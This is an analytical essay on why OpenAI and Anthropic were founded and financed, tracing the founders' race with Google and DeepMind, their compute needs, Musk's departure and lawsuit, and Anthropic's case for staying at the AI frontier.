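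Musk traces OpenAI to a falling-out with Page. He told Tucker Carlson that the two had been close friends, and that Page hadn't taken AI safety seriously enough in their late-night conversations. In one argument, at a party, Page accused him of favouring humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later called this the last straw. Accounts date the argument to either 2013 or July 2015. Musk accepted Altman's plan in June 2015, so if the later date is right, the insult can't be the reason he joined, though it may have hardened a view he already held.

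### The billion-dollar announcement

Greg Brockman, a software engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher at Google, joined Altman in setting up the lab. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email to use a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other people didn't provide. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, a few days after Musk sued the company (OpenAI, 2024).

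The billion-dollar figure was partly meant to help with recruiting. Two weeks later, while editing the opening paragraphs of the announcement, Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. A billion dollars would reassure researchers deciding whether to leave Google that the new lab could survive.

Donors gave far less than the sum announced. By OpenAI's account, its nonprofit had received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors by March 2024. Musk gave $38 million according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though The Decoder cited about $44 million from an earlier version of his complaint. With either figure, the total is roughly $130 million, or about 13% of the announced sum.

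Musk gave most of his money early. He donated over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, according to his amended complaint, quoted in The Hans India's *I'm a fool essentially providing free funding to OpenAI*. He also leased the lab's office in San Francisco and paid its monthly overheads. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, a news item from the trial, lists other large donors, including the video-game executive Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud business, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and foundations linked to Moskovitz and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

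Musk offered to underwrite a billion dollars and gave about 4% of it, but that gap is weak evidence about his convictions in 2016. Nobody seems to have asked him for anything like the full amount in the early years. On 25 February 2016, eleven weeks after the announcement, Altman wrote to him to ask for $20 million a year for three years, according to an exhibit in The Tech Emails Files. A lab with a few dozen staff and modest computers would have struggled to spend much more, so the gap does show how little money the lab needed at that point.

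### Competing for researchers

OpenAI needed people, and the emails read most like a race when they discuss staffing. On 11 December 2015, the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI the next day to try to kill OpenAI. He proposed immediately raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new staff that they were outmanned and outgunned "by a ridiculous margin", but had right on their side.

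Musk wrote about DeepMind again on 19 February 2016, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in a second post in December 2024. He guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. He thought this reasonable "given their resources", and added that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He said OpenAI should find the best people in the world and work with a high sense of urgency.

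Two days later Brockman asked how far to go in matching other companies' salaries. Musk told him to go higher, writing that either OpenAI got the best people in the world or DeepMind would beat it. He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is close to maximum enmity.

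Musk's description of Hassabis's philosophy may well be unfair, and it is one-sided, since no comparable set of private emails from DeepMind is public. But the message is unusually good evidence of what Musk believed, because he was writing to a colleague who already worked for him, wasn't asking anyone for money, and was agreeing to spend more of his own. He may still have exaggerated to make Brockman work harder.

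The researchers' choices are also evidence, because some of them gave up much higher pay. According to Brockman's email to Musk, the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small amount of YC stock. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of the founders about $1.25 million a year. A researcher OpenAI was trying to hire from Google received $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock there. But DeepMind had offered another founder only $250,000, less than OpenAI ended up paying him.

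The pay cuts show that these people strongly preferred OpenAI, but they could have had several reasons. A researcher might have feared a Google monopoly on AGI, liked the promise to publish research openly, or wanted to work with Sutskever. The emails rarely show which of these reasons applied. Altman told Musk that the mission motivated the whole team, but he also thought it wise to raise the team's pay within the day.

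Racing, as defined earlier, also involves less caution, and there is one fairly mild example from this period. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that releasing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever conceded that open publication could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware, and said OpenAI would therefore share less as it came closer to building AI. In the meantime, he argued, sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk's whole reply was "Yup". They accepted some possible danger to compete for staff, though both evidently thought the danger was still years away.

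In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, if OpenAI would help promote Microsoft's cloud service and test its software. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. He wanted no contract, even if that left the supply of computing uncertain, but Altman told him the team wanted the certainty. Microsoft soon dropped the promotional terms, so Musk never had to choose between accepting them and going without a guaranteed supply. Still, a founder who thought computing power would decide who controlled the future might have accepted those terms. Either Musk didn't yet think so, or he cared about OpenAI's independence and his own image nearly as much as about beating DeepMind.

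### Can these emails be trusted?

Musk and OpenAI selected most of the public emails to help their own sides in a lawsuit. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its founding promises by becoming a commercial company. He filed some of the emails with his complaint, and OpenAI published others on its website.

Each side could quote unfairly. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* places an extract from Musk's filing next to the 2017 call notes that the extract draws on. In the extract, Musk insists that any new entity remain essentially philanthropic. The notes contain the same phrase, but they also show him asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation, which leaves a very different impression.

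This selection matters less for the question of why they founded OpenAI, because the two sides agree on the answer. Musk's lawyers filed Altman's email about beating Google, while OpenAI published Musk's email about the threat from DeepMind. Because the case was about money and control, both sides had good reason to produce any message from 2015 or 2016 in which the other admitted to wanting to get rich, but the published emails from those years contain few such admissions. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk, without arguing the point, that everyone involved feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.

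The founders' private messages were also more competitive, and blunter about the race, than their public statements. Brockman wanted the announcement to present OpenAI as a neutral group that would collaborate widely and talk about humanity winning, which he thought would appeal to researchers. The founders had some reason to play down the race in 2015, unlike chief executives addressing investors today.

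Altman's first email deserves less weight as evidence of belief than Musk's later ones. Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who was very rich and had already objected to Google's purchase of DeepMind. If Altman knew about that objection, proposing to beat Google was a good way to get Musk's attention, whatever Altman believed. The idea of a Manhattan Project may also have appealed to Altman if he wanted to run one.

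Musk may also have had other motives. He had lost an argument with Page, and he had lost DeepMind to Google, so he may have wanted to win. He may have thought that he was the right person to manage humanity's most important technology. In 2017 he asked to be chief executive and majority shareholder of a proposed for-profit OpenAI, which suggests that he didn't object in principle to one person having control. These motives are compatible with a winner-take-all belief and partly depend on it, because control of the first AGI is worth fighting over only if that AGI is very powerful.

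Profit seems the least likely motive for founding OpenAI in 2015. The founders chose a nonprofit, had no product planned and donated the money. Musk questioned that structure in November 2015 and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it, but his stated objection was that Y Combinator stock would confuse the staff's incentives.

### The outcome of the trial

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to reject his claims. The jurors found that he had missed the three-year legal deadline for suing. They didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original purpose.

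The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May, and dismissed the claims. She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding on the deadline, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The core claims remained untested as the case headed to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*.

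So the trial did not settle why the co-founders started OpenAI, and even a full verdict might not have helped much. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have considered whether the co-founders misused his donations and broke promises to him to enrich themselves. Those questions mostly concern what the co-founders did after 2016, and a jury could have answered them all without deciding whether fear of Google led them to start the company.

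Daily Sabah reported that people expected the outcome to depend on which billionaire the jury believed, and hours of questioning dealt with Altman's integrity. Testimony given under those conditions, ten years after the events, is weaker evidence than emails written at the time. By then Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI, so he had a commercial interest in how people remembered OpenAI's origins.

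### A cheap race against a rich company

OpenAI's founding is probably the strongest case of people racing on little money. The founders believed that a rival might build AGI first and that this would be terrible. They had no prospect of revenue, and they started anyway. How little money this was becomes clear from a comparison with the $50 billion of compute to which OpenAI has committed for 2026, or about $137 million a day:

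| Sum | Amount | Time it would last at OpenAI's 2026 compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's donations to OpenAI | $38 million | 7 hours |
| DeepMind's fundraising before its sale | $50 million | 9 hours |
| All donations to OpenAI's nonprofit | $130 million | 23 hours |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind | $600 million | 4 days |
| OpenAI's announced funding in 2015 | $1 billion | 7 days |

The founders could compete with so little money because it wasn't yet the main constraint. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build AI because the field lacked key ideas, and that top people produce ideas. He wrote that large clusters of computers were well worth having but mattered less. Belief can substitute for money fairly well under those conditions, since a talented researcher may accept a lower salary for a cause, but it doesn't reduce the price of chips.

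Also, only one side of the race was short of money. Musk feared DeepMind because of its resources, which came from Google's advertising business. If capital had been scarce for everyone in 2014, including Google, DeepMind might have stayed a small company with $23 million in the bank, and Altman would have had no wealthy rival to warn Musk about. The events of 2015 therefore show that a few determined people with very little money of their own will race against a wealthy leader, but not that labs would race if capital were scarce for everyone.

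It doesn't show that they could have kept up for long. By July 2017, OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, and Sutskever was estimating that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had around 100,000.

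## Compute costs force OpenAI to seek outside money, 2017–2020

Sutskever gave his estimate of Google Brain's chips in a 12 July 2017 email titled "The business of building AGI", in which he argued that OpenAI would need far more money than its donors were giving. Seventeen months earlier he had told Musk that large computer clusters mattered less than ideas, but OpenAI's work on a video game seems to have changed his mind.

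### Dota and the size of an experiment

OpenAI was training software to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. The software learned by competing against itself, starting with a one-on-one version of the game. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk in an email that OpenAI later published that each one-on-one experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many graphics processors within two months.

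A large cluster once let a lab run many experiments at the same time, but it couldn't make one big experiment finish sooner. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to split a single experiment across hundreds of processors. A lab could now run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time, and the smallest cluster it needed to stay competitive grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

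Sutskever added in July that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He said researchers lose track of longer runs, and use a bigger model if a run takes less time. Since training time is roughly fixed, the number of chips determines how big the model can be. He compared this to physics, where even the cleverest people can't work out the laws of the universe with a particle accelerator that is too small.

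His immediate request was to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars is more than 70 times what donors ever gave to OpenAI's nonprofit.

The founders sought billions because they expected to need them later. A lack of money wasn't slowing OpenAI down yet. Sutskever wrote in the same email that the bottleneck was the number of smart people trying out ideas. In November Brockman wrote in his journal, extracts of which OpenAI published in 2026, that the lab needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster."

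### Why a bigger budget buys a better model

In 2017 this expectation rested on a few experiments and Sutskever's judgment. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, put it on a firmer footing in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the amount of compute, C:

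loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Similar curves apply to parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training text. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, and ten times the text cuts it by about 20%, as long as nothing else is in short supply. Some of these trends held as the quantity being scaled grew more than ten-million-fold. The exact shape of the network made little difference.

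Halving the loss through compute alone takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. By Sutskever's estimates, Google Brain had roughly 167 times as many graphics processors as OpenAI in 2017. If each lab had used all of its chips to train one language model with the same methods, Google's loss would have been 23% lower than OpenAI's by the formula. To close that gap, OpenAI would have needed to find a method that made each chip 167 times as productive and keep it secret.

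The curves also make it easier for a lab to ask for money, since it can predict how much a larger model will improve before anyone pays for it. However, the lab can only predict the model's loss this way, and predicting which new abilities a lower loss will bring is much harder. Better methods can also improve models without more compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that labs had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion trained with the same compute. But rivals can adopt a published method within months, while a shortage of chips lasts until somebody pays for more.

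### Looking for ten billion dollars

The simplest option was more donations. Emails in the court file show that Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Musk was more pessimistic. According to Brockman's journal, Musk said he had tried hard to persuade Bill Gates to donate, but Gates never stopped by the office. Musk also complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash. His donations by then came to about $35 million, which implies that OpenAI had received only about $50 million in total. He predicted that donors who saw a request for $10 billion would "run to the hills."

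The founders had already discussed turning OpenAI into a company. In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

Negotiations over the next six weeks were mostly about control. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. He told the others that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. But he also wrote that his control would diminish quickly, and that he would be content with 25% of the influence on a board of 16.

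On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that this structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They all feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so the two thought it was foolish to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told him that joining forces offered the best chance of success. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

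This letter is among the better evidence for the founders' beliefs, judged by what they were willing to sacrifice. Sutskever and Brockman had nearly accepted the terms, but they risked losing their largest donor over a danger that would exist only if AGI gave its owner enormous power. They may also have wanted some or all of that power for themselves.

Two other plans failed over the winter. One was an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens, which OpenAI hoped would raise $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018 but withdrew his support by the end of the month, by which time its own leaders had also become less enthusiastic. The other was a merger into Tesla, which would have provided a budget of $1 billion immediately and more each year.

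Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, made the financial case for a merger in an email to Musk. He wrote that DeepMind's running costs in 2016, excluding compute, were around $250 million, which was cheap for a parent company earning about $20 billion a year. He argued that OpenAI was running through its cash and couldn't reach the scale to compete. Karpathy proposed that OpenAI help Tesla build self-driving cars and that the profits pay for AI research.

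OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla. In his journal, Brockman had listed a for-profit company with suitable controls as his and Sutskever's first choice, followed by a well-funded nonprofit and then quitting to do their own thing. They preferred even the existing nonprofit to Tesla.

Musk wrote on 31 January that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board in February. On 26 December he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the effort needed "billions per year immediately".

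Musk left OpenAI even though his fear of a Google victory is better documented than anyone else's. In November, after talking to Musk's liaison Shivon Zilis, Brockman had noted that Musk wasn't going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wondered, "then why not?"

Most of Musk's wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, and even he could not have paid billions a year for long. He had not necessarily given up on the race when he gave up on OpenAI, since he said he would pursue AGI at Tesla. Still, he was unwilling to risk his fortune on a lab he didn't control, and the other founders turned down a billion-dollar budget to avoid working under him. Both sides wanted to beat Google, but each cared more about who would run the lab.

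### A promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a charter in which it said it was worried about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

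This promise fits people who think the first AGI matters enormously but who care more about what kind of developer builds it than about building it themselves. Someone who only wanted to win would not make it. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, their enmity towards a trustworthy rival would be close to zero, but their enmity towards anyone else could still be very high. Brockman had written privately to Musk in January that it didn't matter who won "if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race.

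The promise put little constraint on OpenAI when it was made, though. Nobody was thought to be two years from AGI, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed. The founders' decision to start OpenAI suggests that they did not consider Google a suitable project. The Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's impact on society. That commitment took effect immediately and required billions of dollars.

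OpenAI repeated the promise in March 2019 and said it would merge with a suitable rival even if its investors then received nothing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 didn't mention stepping aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that August. Outsiders would be unwise to count on the promise now, though the omission doesn't prove that the founders were insincere in 2018.

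### Selling a share of the prize

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit. For the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, the limit was 100 times their investment.

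TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion, so some critics considered the company "limited" in name only. OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap individually. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the caps were in single digits by then.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if that cost them their entire investment.

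OpenAI had no product and did not intend to build one. It hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Its first investors were buying a claim on profits from a technology that might never exist, and OpenAI told them that those profits could be orders of magnitude larger than what it would owe them. In the earlier example of two labs competing with limited money, a founder's belief could not make up for a lack of capital. OpenAI got around that limit by offering investors a share of the profits it believed AGI could bring.

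Backers could invest without sharing the belief. Zilis told Musk in March 2018 that four or five large corporations were interested in investing with capped returns, apparently "just for access reasons". Microsoft could also profit without AGI. On 22 July 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became the lab's exclusive cloud provider. The deal would give it a demanding customer and help it develop Azure, its cloud business, but Microsoft (2019) also said that the partnership would power OpenAI's efforts to create AGI.

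OpenAI (2019) said the most obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, but doing so would change its focus. It said it would instead license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that it would not license anything if doing so went against its mission.

For many years, the two companies' contracts also provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) concludes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this provision ended in April 2026. The provision shows that OpenAI took the prospect of AGI seriously enough to bargain over it. Microsoft may have accepted it because it thought AGI was remote.

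The deal was a large concession by OpenAI's earlier standards. In 2016 Musk had balked at promoting Microsoft's cloud in return for cheap computing, but now OpenAI agreed to use that cloud exclusively. Even so, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, described the $1 billion as petty cash compared with what the lab would need.

### What donations could have bought

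Outsiders estimate the cost of a training run from the number of chips, how long they ran and the hourly cost of each chip. The estimate depends heavily on that hourly cost. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, uses the price of renting chips from a cloud company. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) instead spreads the cost of buying chips over their useful life and adds the cost of electricity.

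| Model | Released | Estimated cost of the final training run | Could $130 million have paid for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | $4.3 million rented (AI Index) | Yes, about 30 times |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | $78 million rented (AI Index); $40 million owned (Cottier and colleagues) | Yes, one to three times |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2023 | $191 million rented (AI Index); $30 million owned (Cottier and colleagues) | Only with chips it already owned |
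| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | $170 million rented (AI Index) | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | $490 million (Epoch AI) | No |

All these figures are rough. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of two for GPT-4 and six for Gemini Ultra. Altman has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, though he may have been counting more than the final training run. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 relies partly on xAI's loose statements about how much computing it used. More recent frontier models have probably cost more.

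OpenAI's nonprofit had received $130 million in total donations by 2024, so that is an upper limit for 2015–2018. Musk's remark about supplying 70% of the cash suggests a lower limit of about $50 million. Either sum would easily have covered GPT-3's final training run. For GPT-4, $50 million would have been enough only at the cost of training on owned chips, and $130 million might have paid for one run at Altman's figure, with little left for salaries. Neither sum would have paid for Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B or Grok 4 at rental prices.

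This comparison makes the donations look more adequate than they were. The lower figure for GPT-4 applies only to someone who already has the chips, which Cottier and colleagues estimate would have cost about $800 million to buy. The final training run is also a small part of what a lab spends on research computing. If it were a tenth, the research computing for GPT-3 would have cost about $43 million, and for GPT-4 between $400 million and $780 million. The chips that OpenAI later used for GPT-4 also didn't exist in 2018.

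A lab that follows the leaders can do more with a small budget. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 came close to the best American models on many tests. But DeepSeek trained it almost two years after GPT-4 came out, using chips and methods that weren't available to OpenAI in 2018.

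So donations could probably have kept OpenAI at the frontier until about 2020, and OpenAI did not strictly need Microsoft's $1 billion to build GPT-3. By 2023, a lab funded by donations of this size would have fallen behind, even if its founders believed strongly in the mission.

### Did the founders want to be rich?

Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman sought investors because they wanted wealth and control. The best evidence for this is a journal entry in which Brockman, while considering whether to accept Musk as leader, wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the entry to August 2018, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates it to 2017. The earlier date makes more sense, since Musk had left the board by August 2018.

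Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). He acknowledged that he never made a $100,000 donation he had mentioned while soliciting money in 2015. In their September 2017 letter, he and Sutskever admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. This admission is hard to dismiss because they made it to the people they were negotiating with, long before any lawsuit.

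However, a desire for money doesn't easily explain why Brockman and Sutskever ranked a nonprofit above Tesla, which, unlike a nonprofit, could have given them valuable shares. In the September letter they also said they would give up their equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, if working with Musk required it. They never had to follow through, but the offer and the ranking suggest that independence and the project itself mattered to them at least as much as money.

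Altman's motives are harder to judge. He told Musk in a 2022 text message that he had never held equity in OpenAI. If so, power or status would be a likelier selfish motive than wealth. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Altman said at the trial that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI. The September 2017 letter supports this account, but his testimony adds little to it because he was defending himself against a claim of up to $150 billion.

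The evidence that OpenAI needed outside money is stronger than the evidence about anyone's motives. Musk and Karpathy both thought OpenAI had no chance against Google without it, although they wanted the money to come from Tesla. Shares also helped with hiring. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost people to competitors. Neither point explains why Brockman needed a stake as large as his. The founders probably wanted both to shape AGI and to become rich, and from 2019 they could pursue both goals by raising as much money as possible.

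## Anthropic and the argument that safety-focused labs must stay at the frontier, 2021–2026

Several of the researchers behind the scaling laws left OpenAI at the end of 2020, within a year of publishing them, and founded Anthropic. Siblings Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, formerly its vice president of safety and policy, led the new company. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined the siblings, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

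Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he and his co-founders held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues at OpenAI. The first was that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end. He described the second in a 2025 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, saying that if the technology was going to matter that much, its makers had to get it right. He said the co-founders didn't think OpenAI's leaders took this seriously, but declined to give details.

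Amodei gave both accounts while running a company that competes with OpenAI, so they are weaker evidence than the private emails from OpenAI's founding. But they match what people familiar with the matter told Semafor, a news site, about the group's reasons for leaving.

The founders also had a rough idea of how expensive training could become. Amodei said in the same talk that they had measured the scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that the trends would continue up to $10 billion.

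### Investors who shared the belief

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for research that needed a lot of computing. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had earlier backed DeepMind, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. A second round in 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff, raised $580 million. About $500 million of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in return for non-voting shares.

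Tallinn invested in AI because he considered it a threat. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care." He also worried that funding Anthropic was adding a competitor and speeding everyone up, which he called "proliferation".

This was outside finance, but it might end for different reasons than ordinary venture capital. An investor who cares mainly about who builds AGI may accept a lower return and has a reason to keep investing when profits disappoint, while ordinary venture capitalists would stop.

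But investors who believed in the cause still needed money to invest. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt had made their fortunes in technology companies, and Bankman-Fried's came from a cryptocurrency boom. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic didn't have to repay the investment, but it could expect no more money from FTX. A general fall in technology shares and cryptocurrencies would have reduced most of these investors' wealth at the same time.

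The first two rounds also raised too little money. They came to about $704 million, which would have covered about two months of Anthropic's 2025 training costs, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Anthropic therefore turned to ordinary investors quite early. Google had put in $300 million by the time Tallinn spoke to Semafor in 2023. Later that year, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in connection with its third funding round. Tallinn had turned down a board seat and argued for an AI safety researcher he trusted. If he meant to displace investors who didn't care about safety, he managed it for about two years. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, more than 500 times as much as it raised in the round Tallinn led.

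### Why a company that fears AI would build it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the company's reasons for existing. Its argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is probably coming soon, whether or not Anthropic helps to build it.
2. Much of the research needed to make it safe requires the most capable models.
3. A lab that builds such models can influence how others build theirs.
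4. So a careful lab should compete at the frontier.

Anthropic based its case for expecting powerful AI soon on scaling. It estimated that compute had increased about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and perhaps another 50-fold by 2023. It expected a further 1,000-fold increase over the next five years and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. A later summary of its position, quoted by a commenter called kouteiheika, makes the assumption explicit in the phrase "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

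One problem with this argument is that Anthropic's staff are partly responsible for the trend they cite. The company says its founding team led the work on GPT-3. A forecast that labs will keep scaling also includes a forecast of what Anthropic itself will do. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive eventually, the timing could matter a great deal, since arrival in 2035 instead of 2028 would give safety researchers seven more years.

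Anthropic concedes that its whole picture may be "completely wrongheaded" and that a slower transition might be preferable, but answers that it has to prepare for the outcome it expects. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that people who want a pause should focus on producing compelling evidence of danger, because the existing arguments were nowhere near strong enough to make rival powers stop. That is a fair point about governments, but it bears less on whether Anthropic itself should add to the pressure. In the same interview, Amodei noted that a single law could bind all the Western labs.

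The claim that safety researchers need frontier models has better support. Anthropic argues that models' behaviour changes as they get larger, sometimes suddenly, and that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model learns to follow written principles, partly by criticising its own answers. Researchers need to retrain models and study their internal workings, so buying access to another company's model isn't enough.

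Not all safety research fits this description. *Core views* reports that Anthropic had success on small language models with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic also planned to deliberately train deceptive tendencies into small models, since doing so with a large one might be dangerous. DeepSeek has published the weights of a strong model, which outsiders can study and modify. Anthropic worries that careful researchers would end up with models "far behind the frontier". This is a good reason to stay within a year or so of the leaders, but it is a weak reason to try to overtake them and not a reason to sell the model.

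The best evidence of Anthropic's influence is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied the development of more capable models to stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the same principles later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei also thinks a visibly responsible lab makes regulators more likely to take action against the others.

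The researcher and designer Andy Matuschak was unconvinced, and in *Anthropic*, a public note on *Core views*, he asks why other labs would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work. Those labs' later frameworks are a partial answer, though it's hard to know what the labs would have done otherwise, and copying a policy document takes little effort. Anthropic now says that its own policy failed to create much agreement about risk and that governments have moved slowly.

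Matuschak's other objection seems more serious. He points out that such a company and its founders, funders and staff will all have enormous incentives to accelerate. If Anthropic claims that it will resist them, he thinks it owes readers a much longer explanation. *Core views* calls the problem a "balancing act" and promises commitments that outsiders could check. Three years later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

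*Core views* also contains some tension. It describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very powerful AI safe, so developers must not build it. It adds that Anthropic should act as though this scenario might be real until it has enough evidence against it. Read strictly, that would rule out much of what a frontier lab does. Anthropic's answer is that only a lab with frontier models could gather convincing evidence that the scenario is real and then warn the world. This works only if the lab is willing to give up its business once it has that evidence.

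### Holding back Claude

Anthropic's main evidence of restraint is its delay in releasing Claude, its first chatbot. It trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market Anthropic might have had. Tallinn also told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier.

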